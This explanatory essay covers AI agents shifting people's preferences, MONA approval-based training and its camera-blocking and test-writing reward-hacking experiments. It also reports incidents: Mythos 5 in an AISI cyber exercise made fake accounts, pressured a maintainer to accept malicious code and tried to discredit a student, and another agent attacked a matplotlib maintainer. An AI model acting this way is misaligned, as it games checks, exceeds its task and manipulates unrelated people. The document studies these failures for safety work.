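Developers rarely use population-based training on a live agent, but several ordinary practices could have a similar effect. The clearest theoretical case is repeated fine-tuning on a long-term measure. Suppose a company trains a model to predict, for each possible reply, how likely the user is to still be subscribed in six months, and the agent sends the reply with the highest prediction. If some replies keep subscribers by changing what users want, the predictions include that effect, even though the agent appears to plan only one step ahead.

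After each release, the company retrains the predictor on what users did under the latest version. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, these rounds converge on the same policy as far-sighted reinforcement learning. They caution that such predictions are hard to obtain and that real users and platforms keep changing. They advise treating the system's effective horizon as the longest period covered by any measure it optimises.

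Retraining alone is a weaker route to an incentive to influence people. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) reviews research on models that change the data on which their successors learn. Under certain conditions, repeated retraining settles on a model that suits people as its predecessor changed them. This can happen without selecting models for making people easier to please. That selection begins when a company adds a long-term measure to the training score or keeps whichever version did best over several months.

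Commercial retention targets can do both. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes training Ash, a mental health chatbot, on such targets. The paper's model predicts how users will behave over the next few messages and whether they will return in the following days. In a three-week live test with about 6,700 users in each group, the newly trained version raised the share of users returning after one day by 2.15 percentage points and after seven days by 2.60 points.

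In simulation, rewarding only the user's agreement achieved 95% of the retention gain from rewarding a mixture of 26 signals, while rewarding only predicted returns achieved about half. The simulation is better at ranking policies than at measuring the size of their effects, but the result suggests that a short-term signal can largely substitute for a distant target. Under the agreement reward, simulated users wrote shorter messages and expressed less distress, which Zhu, Cahn and colleagues interpret as people disclosing less rather than feeling better.

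They released the version trained on the mixture instead, and its real users also showed more insight and more positive emotion. The study shows that a company can train and compare chatbots by whether users return, and that safeguards can catch some bad ways of bringing them back. It didn't measure whether users' preferences had changed, so it is not evidence that the chatbot kept users coming back by changing what they wanted.

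Memory can carry results from one session to the next even if the underlying model never changes. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) simulated 100 rounds of conversations between users and a customer-service agent that stored its past experiences. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The study concluded that a single such incident can trigger later misbehaviour, such as offering refunds nobody has requested. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) found that memory raised the rate of sycophantic failures in personal agents from 19.3% to roughly 37.5–44.9%.

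*SEABench* (2026) uses the term "endogenous misalignment" for cases where an agent's own updates make it unsafe under ordinary user pressure and feedback, without an attacker. These findings show that memory can change an agent's conduct. It is conjecture that an agent would also remember and repeat whatever gradually made its users easier to please.

The same is true of competition between models. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences and suggests that optimised output could increasingly shape people's preferences in the long run. It did not test this on real people, who might know more than the simulated audiences and punish invented claims.

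Selection for foresight may also be weaker in practice than in the unit tests. Foresight emerged in those tests mostly in large populations with frequent selection, whereas a company may compare only a few versions of an agent and wait months for each result. In the bus line example, suppose the charity trains an agent only on residents' immediate ratings of its letters, but tries several versions in different towns and keeps the one that wins the most votes. The training horizon is one letter, but the charity chooses between versions based on a year of results. With only five towns, luck might decide which version survives, but with hundreds of campaigns the charity could select for agents that slowly change voters' preferences, even though no single rating rewarded this.

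## Whether an agent trained short-sightedly can plan far ahead

Suppose the charity avoids this kind of selection and trains its agent only on residents' immediate ratings of each letter. The agent then gains nothing by working on voters now for the sake of later rewards, but it may also be unable to run a twelve-month campaign. The argument that it can't has three premises:

1. Long tasks require actions whose value lies in distant results. Asking the council for a trial bus in month three achieves nothing that month, and matters only because of the vote in month twelve.
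2. Training reinforces such an action only if something gives it credit for those results. The credit can come from rewards that arrive later or from someone's estimate of them.
3. Whatever supplies the credit also makes it worthwhile to change people. If a trial bus earns credit for the votes it will bring, so does a false rumour that brings as many.

If all three are true, a designer has to choose between an agent that can't plan and one that has its old incentive back.

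### Foresight from an overseer

The most developed reply is *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, which rejects the third premise. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent learns only from its immediate reward, but that reward includes an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be later. Paul Christiano described a similar aim in 2014 under the name "approval-directed agents".

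In state s_i, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns to choose the action a_i that maximises

r(s_i, a_i) + E[γ r(s_{i+1}, a_{i+1}) + γ² r(s_{i+2}, a_{i+2}) + … + γ^(T−i) r(s_T, a_T)],

where T is the last step, E is an average over what might happen, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A MONA agent maximises only

r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i).

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the non-myopic approval. The overseer can be a person, a committee or another AI model, but must give the approval without observing what the action led to.

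Suppose that in month three the bus-line agent could add a question to a residents' survey asking what they fear most about growing old, and in month eleven use the answers to write frightening letters about life without a bus. If the scheme wins votes, ordinary training also rewards the agent for having asked the survey question, so it learns to ask it. Under MONA, the agent's reward for the question depends only on what the overseer thinks of it in month three. She doesn't have to guess what it is for, as long as she sees no reason to rate it above an ordinary question about bus routes. She then judges the frightening letters separately in month eleven.

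Farquhar and colleagues call such a scheme a multi-step reward hack. It earns a high score for something the designer wouldn't want, and it depends on at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone.

The MONA paper also proves which variables each kind of agent has an incentive to control, using the same causal diagrams as the work on current-reward objectives. When choosing action a_i, which immediately affects state s_i, an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every state from s_i to s_T and every reward from r_i to r_T. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only s_i and the two parts of its immediate reward. Its action can still affect later states, but no chain of arrows in the diagram leads from those states to anything that counts towards the action's score.

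Voters' opinions next month are part of those later states, so the agent has no incentive of its own to change them. But the overseer may approve a letter because she expects it to change opinions, which would give the agent an influence incentive in Carroll and colleagues' sense. An agent trained with MONA can therefore still have reason to persuade people, but that depends on what the overseer expects and approves of.

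### How much an approved agent can achieve

A short-sighted agent can in principle plan as well as its overseer, or better. Suppose the charity's campaign manager would win the vote 40% of the time by herself. For each action the agent could take, she estimates the chance of winning if she took over immediately afterwards. The agent can always take the action she would take, which has a 40% chance of winning at the start, so if it always picks the highest-rated action, it does at least as well as she would. If it finds a first move that she correctly rates at 46%, it does better. Farquhar and colleagues prove this in general for approval that accurately reflects how well an expert would do from the next state onwards.

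They also prove that the MONA agent is optimal if the approval reflects the best possible policy instead of the expert's. This refutes the claim that short-sighted training can't produce long-range competence, but it also shows why the third premise is hard to avoid. If the reward is 1 for winning the vote, the best possible policy includes any deception that works, and approval based on a perfect forecast of reward would give credit for every step of it. MONA is safer only when the approval reflects what the overseer understands and considers good, rather than whatever leads to a win.

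The second premise also has an exception. A language model trained only to predict the next word can write a coherent paragraph, so an agent may be able to plan without ever being rewarded for it. Agents built on language models start with much of this ability. Removing the incentive for a long-term scheme therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will never attempt one, and Farquhar and colleagues don't claim that it does.

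### Writing tests and blocking a camera

In their first experiment, a small language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved programming problems in two steps, first writing ten tests that a correct program should pass and then writing the program. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score depended on how many of those tests it passed, with a small penalty for long code. The researchers told Gemini to act as a bad programmer at the start, because it already solved such problems well and would otherwise have had little to learn.

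Ordinary training also rewarded the agent for writing tests that its program later passed. The agent learned to write tests that were correct but easy to pass, often because they all had the same answer. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on proper tests that the researchers had kept back. The MONA agent had a lower measured score but did better on those tests. Both agents received the same ratings at each step, and both tried writing easy tests during training, but only the ordinary agent had a reason to continue.

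In a podcast interview, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of the paper's lead authors, why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests anyway. A trivial test can be correct, so it should earn as much as a thorough one. Lindner answered that the rating model probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team didn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

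In a campaign, MONA removes the agent's incentive to prepare a trick, but training doesn't discourage such preparation if the overseer rates it as highly as honest preparation. The agent's behaviour then depends on its inclinations before training. Lindner expects human overseers to resemble the rating model, because preparations for a trick usually look strange even to someone who can't say what is wrong with them.

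Another experiment, Camera Dropbox, allowed longer plans. An agent on a small grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera pointed at the hole ends the task when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push in two boxes and score twice. Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera, while the fully myopic MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

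The researchers also varied the horizon and the quality of the approval. An agent with M-step myopia maximises

r_I(s_i, a_i) + γ r_I(s_{i+1}, a_{i+1}) + … + γ^M r_I(s_{i+M}, a_{i+M}) + r_A(s_{i+M+1}, a_{i+M+1}),

so it plans M steps ahead by itself and relies on approval for everything after that. The approval came from a policy that did the task properly, with random errors added. The larger the errors, the further ahead the agent had to plan to do the task at all, but agents that planned too far ahead blocked the camera. Even with large errors, some horizon in between gave good performance without hacking. The researchers could find that horizon because they could see when the agent was cheating. A designer whose agent has hidden its influence would have no such guide.

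A further experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. Instead, the agents tried several ways of signalling to each other but settled on ordinary bidding, as they did under MONA. The paper therefore has no evidence that MONA prevents collusion between agents. This gap matters in a town where residents and opponents have agents too.

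### Approval that depends on results

The reply to the third premise depends on not basing approval on observed results. In a separate experiment with loan applications, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of a model finish the task after each action. When they used the result as approval, multi-step hacking returned.

They describe six ways of forming approval. They expect those that depend more on results to be less safe but usually to earn higher measured rewards. The table applies each one to a letter from the bus-line agent, from safest to least safe.

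| How the overseer judges the letter | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help if she ran the rest of the campaign | Rejects plans she couldn't carry out herself |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent continues | Misses effects she doesn't foresee |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a betting market on the vote | Traders may realise that a misleading letter will work and raise its price |
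| Finishes the campaign herself in a simulated or real town and observes the vote | The agent may steer her into completing a scheme without noticing |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulated town and observes the vote | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |
| Lets the agent finish in the real town and observes the vote | Identical to ordinary training |

The test-writing and camera experiments used the second method, which the researchers expect to be the right choice in many cases. The betting market shows that better forecasts don't always make approval safer. A market that predicts votes accurately gives credit to whatever wins votes, and the overseer who relies on its price may never learn why the price rose.

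*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined what happens when the approval has to be learned. Heath trained one simple model to predict whether an action belonged to intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belonged to hacking, then used the difference between the two predictions as the approval.

| Training | Runs that hacked | Runs that behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
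| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best pilot run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows reuse the original team's published data. The third comes from a single pilot run of 1,536 training steps, while the original work used about a million. Heath cautions that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the zero in the third row is weak evidence of safety. More training might improve the agent or bring the hacking back.

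The learned approval also relied on examples of hacking. The original method was meant for cases where nobody can recognise the bad behaviour, so nobody could label such examples. Heath lists recommenders that gradually shift their users' preferences among the problems MONA might suit, and considers the main difficulty to be getting approval to reflect what users value rather than how much they click.

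### What the overseer has to foresee

MONA doesn't prevent an agent from cheating within a single step. Flattery is the standard example, as in a letter telling a resident that sensible people like her support the bus line, and clickbait is another. The agent can also flatter its overseer. It has an incentive to control her approval, so it gains by describing its plans in whatever way she finds most convincing. Farquhar and colleagues suggest letting the agent explain its actions before the overseer rates them, but they warn that this makes single-step hacking more likely.

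Lindner told Filan that single-step tricks are easier to catch because an agent has fewer ways to mislead someone in one step than in ten. Over many steps, it can also lead the overseer into situations she doesn't understand, where she is more likely to trust the score than her own judgement. In the programming experiment, one single-step trick available to an agent was to write a program that just listed the expected answer to each test, but the penalty for long code was enough to discourage that.

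This advantage depends on the size of a step. The researchers recommend making each step small enough that the overseer can evaluate it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable harm in one step. For a software agent, a step might be a single web request. The bus-line agent could send a letter to all 20,000 voters with a single command, but judging the letter's effects could take weeks.

To judge the letter properly, the overseer has to predict how it will affect its readers, the people they talk to, the newspaper and the council. A preference-shift penalty requires the same kind of estimate, with the same limits on predicting effects across many people. But a mistake has different consequences. Training against a penalty favours influence through any channel that the penalty's model omits, such as the trial bus. If a MONA overseer overlooks the bus's effect on people's tastes, she gives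 the agent no credit for it, so the agent has no reason to seek that effect, even though residents may still come to like buses.

This protection fails if she predicts the votes correctly without knowing why people will vote that way. An experienced campaigner may approve a certain kind of letter because she knows it works, without realizing that it works by frightening people. The agent would then learn to send frightening letters, though neither she nor the agent had intended to frighten anyone.

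Limiting approval to what the overseer understands also excludes good plans that she doesn't understand. The paper's example is move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo program played against the champion Lee Sedol in a 2016 game of Go. Top players first thought the move was a mistake and only later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer rating each move in advance would have rated it poorly. Rejecting good moves in Go has no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. In a town vote, a strategy that nobody understands might be a brilliant way of informing people or an effective way of misleading them, and nobody could tell which from the result.

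MONA could also support a preference-shift penalty. Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that has learned to make money by emailing malicious software. A scanner catches the emails, and ordinary training against the scanner could teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent wouldn't learn this multi-step strategy, because compressing the code doesn't look useful to the overseer. Similarly, an ordinary agent under a preference-shift penalty might learn to take early steps that set up influence the penalty's model can't detect. If the estimated shift counted only towards the approval of each separate action, those early steps would earn no reward. Nobody appears to have tested MONA with such a penalty.

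### Short-sighted training and far-sighted thinking

Researchers had argued about whether approval solves the problem well before the MONA experiments. In 2020, Richard Ngo set out the case against myopic training. His first objection was that a supervisor who rates an action in advance has to foresee everything that would make it useful. DeepMind only had to recognise a win to train AlphaGo by its results. Rating each move would have required people who understood the game better than the program did.

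His second argument is that approval doesn't change which behaviour is best. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s. From any such function, one can construct an ordinary reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × (highest M available in the next state, s′).

A far-sighted agent values an action at its reward plus γ times the best value it can get afterwards. If later actions are worth their approval, the two γ terms cancel and the action is worth its own approval, M(s, a). For example, suppose γ is 1, asking for a trial bus has an approval of 0.6, and the best action after that has an approval of 0.5, after which the task ends. The constructed reward is 0.1 for the first action and 0.5 for the second, totalling 0.6.

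The same actions are therefore best for a short-sighted agent trained on M and a far-sighted one trained on R. If the approval reflects distant results, both agents do better by thinking about distant results. Myopic training describes how an agent receives credit and doesn't determine what it thinks about. Ngo acknowledged that the two agents can diverge if an agent can tamper with its own training, but doubted that an agent would discover how to do so by accident.

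Ngo's third argument concerns manipulation, and Filan put a version of it to Lindner. Suppose an agent writes a book one paragraph at a time, and a supervisor rates each paragraph by imagining how the book will continue. If the planned book contains propaganda for AI, she may be persuaded as she imagines it and so approve the first paragraph. Ngo anticipated the reply that she wouldn't imagine the book in enough detail to be persuaded. He argued that she then couldn't approve other detailed plans either, such as building a rocket, where the supervisor has to know months ahead which bolts will be needed.

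This dilemma looks less severe for a campaign than for a rocket. An overseer can refuse to approve any plan whose success depends on letters she hasn't read. This would rule out some good plans as well as some manipulative ones, but the agent could still do much of its work one letter at a time.

Rohin Shah, who later became the senior author of the MONA paper, agreed in 2020 that myopic training probably doesn't produce myopic thinking. He thought its main benefit was that a small mistake in approval is unlikely to make disastrous behaviour optimal, whereas a small mistake in an ordinary reward can. This is because each disastrous step would also have to look good to the person rating it. He gave the example of a program that learned to steer a boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing a race. A person rating each move wouldn't have approved of the circles.

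Ngo answered that a person who noticed the circles could also correct an ordinary reward. Ngo and Shah agreed that their main disagreement was whether people can judge actions without predicting the consequences. Ngo thought that they mostly can't when strategies are new and difficult, so approval would have the same faults as the rewards it replaced. Shah thought that people often judge by habit and principle, and that AI assistance could keep the overseer more capable than the agent.

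The MONA experiments support Shah on one point. With the same imperfect ratings, passing credit backwards through time was enough to make the agent exploit a flaw that was otherwise harmless. The experiments also support Ngo's warning that letting the supervisor watch a whole attempt before rating its steps would leave more room for manipulation, even though it would make training easier. Hacking returned when approval depended on results, as that warning suggests. Neither finding settles the argument about the book, because no experiment involved a supervisor who imagined an agent's future plans and was persuaded by them.

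### An agent that cares only about its next action

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wanted the agent's goals to be short-sighted, not only its training. In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021), he proposed agents that care about their next action but not about its long-term consequences. Such an agent could still do long-range work if its goal were to act as a trustworthy far-sighted process would. His example was an idealised person who can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. The agent would reason about distant consequences, but only to work out what that process would do. Hubinger argued that it would have no reason to deceive its developers, because it wouldn't care about anything the deception could achieve later.

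Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of such proposals, objected that the work requires looking far ahead. If an AI designs a microscopic machine that has to function for days, something must have chosen the design for its effects days later. This holds even if each part of the AI is short-sighted, just as a computer can plan although its transistors don't. He also thought that imitations of a trustworthy person would be imperfect, and that scaling them up to do huge amounts of work would be deadly.

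Hubinger accepted that the agent would have to reason about the far future, and said the proposal concerned the purpose of that reasoning. He also accepted that an agent that imitates a deceptive process will deceive, so the process has to be honest. Ngo asked why an agent trained to imitate a far-sighted process wouldn't adopt that process's goals. Hubinger replied that training on imitation alone would probably produce the wrong goals. The plan therefore required tools for checking, early in training, whether an agent had a short-sighted goal, and he expected this to be the hardest part.

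Hubinger and Yudkowsky both expect a useful agent to reason about distant consequences, but they disagree about whether developers can separate that reasoning from wanting the consequences. Even if developers could separate the two completely, that would answer only part of the question for the voters. An agent that perfectly imitated an honest campaigner would persuade them honestly, but one that imitated a ruthless campaigner would manipulate them without deceiving its developers.

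### Caring about how a result comes about

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, questioned the third premise from the other direction. The agent he described plans far ahead and wants distant results, but also cares about things other than the future state of the world, as people often do. A restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another and back again seems irrational if all that matters is which pizza he ends up with. His behavior makes sense if he also enjoys making the waiter run.

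Byrnes's agent gives each plan two scores. One measures how well the plan fits a result, such as a world with many paperclips, and the other how well it fits a description of the whole course of events, such as "the humans will remain in control". An agent that only had to leave humans in control at the end could take power away from them and hand it back later. The bus-line agent might similarly score its plans by the chance of winning and by whether residents make up their own minds along the way. A plan to manipulate residents would do well on the first score but badly on the second.

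One critic objected that a powerful planner would look for plans that merely appear to satisfy the second description. Byrnes replied that an agent that really holds the value would not do this, just as someone who wants to save the rainforest would refuse a machine that made her believe she had saved it. He acknowledged that two people who want to save the rainforest may disagree about unusual cases, and that an agent's understanding of "control" could fail in situations unlike any it had learned from. Another critic pointed out that nobody had stated the proposal mathematically.

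Byrnes presented the idea as a direction for research and has since become somewhat more sceptical of it. With this approach, the designer would not have to shorten the horizon. But "residents make up their own minds" is no easier to define than a legitimate change of preference, and the agent would have to learn what that means and learn to care about it.

### How developers train agents for long tasks

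Whether anyone would use MONA depends largely on cost, the subject of Ngo's first argument. The training methods that developers published in 2026 mostly reward results. In *Li²SAO* (2026), a coding agent works for up to 300 turns or an hour, and its reward depends only on whether the finished code passes its tests. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, learns from complete attempts and loses points for malformed, invented or repeated tool calls. These examples are openly published, and the leading companies may train their own models differently.

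Rewarding results brings large gains. *T1* (2026) trained an agent to work in a computer's command line. Copying demonstrations raised its score on a standard test by 5.6 percentage points, and reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward added another 14.6 points. On a test with longer tasks, reinforcement learning improved the average reward by 18.2% over copying alone. A developer who gave up rewards for results would have to find another way to get these gains.

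But training on results alone becomes less effective as tasks grow longer. If an agent gets through each of twenty stages half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) proves that the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the task. In one simulation, a single success took more than 12 million attempts. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) raises the safety concern that a reward for the final state leaves every earlier step unconstrained, and lists MONA among the possible remedies.

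Developers increasingly reward individual steps as well as final results, and this usually improves performance. *Tev* (2026) rewarded partial progress, which raised the share of long tasks that a mid-sized model could solve within five attempts from 17% to 28%. The share for Claude Fable 5 was 33%. *ProCredit* (2026) found that the benefit came from crediting progress to the turn in which it happened.

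These step rewards look similar to MONA's approval but depend on what the agent's actions led to. *ProCredit* reads progress from the state of the environment. *AttnSR* (2026) estimates which earlier steps mattered to the final answer, then rewards or penalises them according to how that answer turned out. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) uses hindsight to pick out the decisions that had the largest consequences. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) comes closest to MONA, because its judge sees only the next state after each action, but it then adds the final result to every step's reward:

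reward for a step = final result + average of the judge's scores for that step.

For agents that operate a computer, Shah would also let the overseer see the immediate result of an action, such as the page that a click opens. Adding the final result departs further from MONA, because every step then earns credit for whatever the whole plan achieved. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary agents also received a rating at every step, and they still learned to hack. Current step-level feedback is therefore not evidence that developers have removed the incentive for long schemes.

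Approval without results would also require a great deal of human judgement. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, cites a well-known mathematics study in which rating every step of a solution produced better results than rating only the answer. The study needed 800,000 human ratings. If the bus-line agent took 50 actions on each of 200 working days, a single practice campaign would require 10,000 ratings, so 800,000 would cover only 80 campaigns. The agent's actions would also be harder to rate, because a letter to a voter, unlike a line of mathematics, doesn't contain most of what a rater needs to check it.

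Language models could do most of the rating, but the agent would then be trained on their mistakes too. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each component added to a reward gives the agent another thing to exploit.

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because the possible harm was still limited and developers could first improve their monitoring. They made an exception for safety properties so important that even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. Agents now take on much longer tasks, but nobody appears to have measured how much worse a capable agent would do on them if it learned only from approval given in advance. The known results for MONA come from two-step tasks with a small language model and from a grid where the only trick is to push a box in front of a camera.

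## Testing whether the penalty works in an agent that acts in the world

None of the published results for these methods comes from a long project among real people, so a developer who uses one of the methods has to test the finished agent. The test needs evidence from outside the training simulator, because any effects the simulator leaves out would also be missing from a test run inside it.

### Leaving out a channel on purpose

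A developer can find out whether influence moves to unpenalised channels by creating one deliberately. Suppose a simulated town includes both letters and the trial bus, and both change what residents want. The developer trains three copies of the agent: one without a penalty, one with a penalty on both channels, and one with a penalty on letters only. The simulator records the bus's effect on residents in all three cases, but the third agent's training score ignores it. Comparing the first and third agents gives

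displacement rate = (rise in influence through the bus) / (fall in influence through letters).

The rate is 100% for the earlier agent that needed 10 units of influence, and zero for the one that earned points per unit and had separate costs. The copy penalised on both channels shows whether the developer could have penalised both without the agent giving up on the campaign.

Williams and colleagues ran something close to this test without planning to, when they filtered out their model's lies about failed bookings.

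A high displacement rate is a clear warning, but a low one may only mean that the agent is too weak to think of asking the council for a bus, which a stronger agent might do. The developer can check whether the agent is able to do this by briefly rewarding it for making this request. The test also covers only channels that somebody thought of and could simulate. Repeating it with a different channel left out each time gives a range of rates, but a channel that nobody thought of may be unlike any that were tested.

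### How many people a survey needs

Testing in a real town avoids the simulator's errors. In the simplest trial, the agent writes to a random half of the voters, and researchers then survey both halves. The more people answer, the smaller the shift the trial can detect.

Let p be the share of people who support the bus line, n the number surveyed in each group, and δ the shift to be detected. Chance alone makes the measured difference between the groups vary, with a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n). Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a shift that is really there. For that, δ has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

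n ≈ 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p)/δ² ≈ 16 × p(1 − p)/δ².

Reliably detecting a one-point shift when support is around 50% requires 16 × 0.25/0.0001, or 40,000, people in each group. The town has only 20,000 voters, too few to reliably detect a shift that was enough to reverse the expected result of the vote.

| Shift to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 7 points, the whole campaign | about 820 |
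| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 2 points | 10,000 |
| 1 point | 40,000 |
| 0.035 points, one of 200 equally effective actions | about 33 million |

Even if every voter took part, the trial could reliably detect only shifts of two points or more. A more affordable survey of 1,000 people in each group would miss a three-point shift nearly three-quarters of the time, so a finding of "no significant effect" would be little evidence that the agent kept to a three-point ceiling. Showing that an agent is under its ceiling can be as hard as detecting a small shift. If the ceiling is three points and the true shift is two, the survey has to be precise enough to detect a one-point difference.

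Surveying the same people before and after the campaign can help. If s is the share of people whose answer changes between the two surveys for any reason, comparing the changes in the two groups requires

n ≈ 16 × s/δ².

Detecting a one-point shift takes 8,000 people in each group if 5% of people change their answer between surveys, and 32,000 if 20% do. The town could barely supply the smaller number. The 20% figure may be more realistic, since the participants interviewed by Park and colleagues gave a different answer about a fifth of the time when asked again two weeks later, though the questions were not the ones used here. Taking the first survey may also influence people's answers to the second.

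### Comparing whole towns

Residents influence one another, so comparing two halves of a town can badly misstate the campaign's effect. An assessor can instead compare towns with the agent to towns without it, using vote counts instead of a survey, but this gives only one result per town.

The same formula applies, with variation between towns in place of variation between people. If support in otherwise similar towns has a standard deviation of five points, detecting a seven-point shift requires 16 × 5²/7², or eight to nine towns in each group, and detecting a one-point shift requires 400 towns in each group.

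The baseline depends on what happens in the comparison towns. The trial compares the agent with doing nothing if those towns have no campaign, and with an ordinary campaign if the charity sends human campaigners there. In the earlier example, the agent and the ordinary campaign differed by two points, and detecting that difference would take 100 towns in each group.

Such a trial detects influence through the council, the newspaper or a route nobody thought of, as long as it stays within the town, but it won't identify the route. An average can also hide a large effect on a few people, or two effects that cancel out. The votes also come in only after the agent has influenced the voters.

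### Belief change in conversations

Studies of conversations with AI models need far fewer people because they test for larger effects. With 244 people in each of two groups, a study can reliably detect a shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation on a rating scale.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask a language model for advice while it secretly pursued a harmful aim. Some of them used an interface that labelled manipulative tactics in the model's replies, explained them and tracked them over the conversation. These people's beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's aim. They also rated its advice as more biased and its intentions as worse.

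An assessor could adapt this design to judge what kind of influence an agent has. If a letter changes residents' minds about the bus line, but the same letter with its tactics labelled does not, the letter probably relied on a tactic they would reject if they noticed it. Labels may also make people distrust good advice, so the assessor would have to test labelled letters from an honest campaigner too.

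The study's pilot shows that results depend heavily on the choice of test case. Its twelve participants rated eight statements, then picked a topic from those they were relatively unsure about. People are easier to sway on such topics than on settled convictions. The first version of the manipulative model was often so blatant that participants noticed the manipulation without labels, so the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment.

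In this study, as in Google DeepMind's larger study of manipulation, the researchers knew which beliefs to ask about, and they asked the people who had talked to the model. But an open-ended agent can affect a belief that nobody thought to measure, in someone it was never supposed to contact.

### Fake accounts and a software maintainer

That happened in July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to solve a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, on a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

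In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake accounts, and used the accounts to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, a student in Texas warned the maintainer, and the agent tried to discredit the student from a separate account. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

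A preference-shift penalty built on a model of the agent's users would have covered AISI's staff at most. No designer would have listed the volunteer maintainer of an unrelated project among the people whose preferences the agent might change, so the estimated shift from the fake accounts would have been zero. The accounts were the same kind of channel as the trial bus in the bus line example. They could have made the maintainer believe that other programmers wanted the change, which counts as influence under the broad notion of a cognitive state.

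The maintainer also wasn't persuaded. A survey of his views before and after would have found no shift towards accepting the code, and an assessor who relied on it would have passed the agent. Tests that measure only changes in people miss failed attempts to change them, and the same approach may work on the next person.

AISI was not testing a preference-shift penalty, so we can't tell from this case whether one would have prevented the behaviour. The agent also had a different reason for influencing someone than the agent in Bob's case. It needed the maintainer's approval only as a step towards solving the exercise, and had nothing to gain from making him easier to please. The bus-line agent would have the same kind of reason to influence a councillor.

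The conditions were unusual too. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise appear unsolvable unless the agent went beyond the intended task, although the agent also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed. The agent had no instruction not to deceive people, because AISI had thought this unnecessary for models with alignment training. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

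At least one case has occurred outside a test. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected an autonomous agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Anthropic described the incident in a summary of its research on such failures.

The AISI incident also showed that separate test runs can affect each other, though assessors usually treat them as independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. In a trial with many towns, agents in one town could similarly leave material online that affects the agents or residents of another.

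### Asking the agent what it would do

AISI then investigated the causes and introduced the work in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The full results are in a technical report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The researchers returned Mythos 5 to the point just before it submitted the malicious code, this time in a simulation without internet access. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the agent's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise or that the internet was real.

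When the researchers asked Mythos 5 separately about an attack, it usually answered, after about four such additions, that the attack would be harmful and outside its task, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in circumstances where they answered that doing so would hurt real people, although the gap between answers and behaviour was smaller for some models when the question was worded differently.

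Mythos 5 was still unusual. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in Anthropic's replays from one point in the record, the model began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

These results count against relying on the easiest test of a penalty, which is to describe a manipulative letter to the agent and ask whether it would send it. An agent might say no and still send the letter late in a long campaign it was losing. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they didn't have enough information about the training to confirm this.

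### Reading plans and messages

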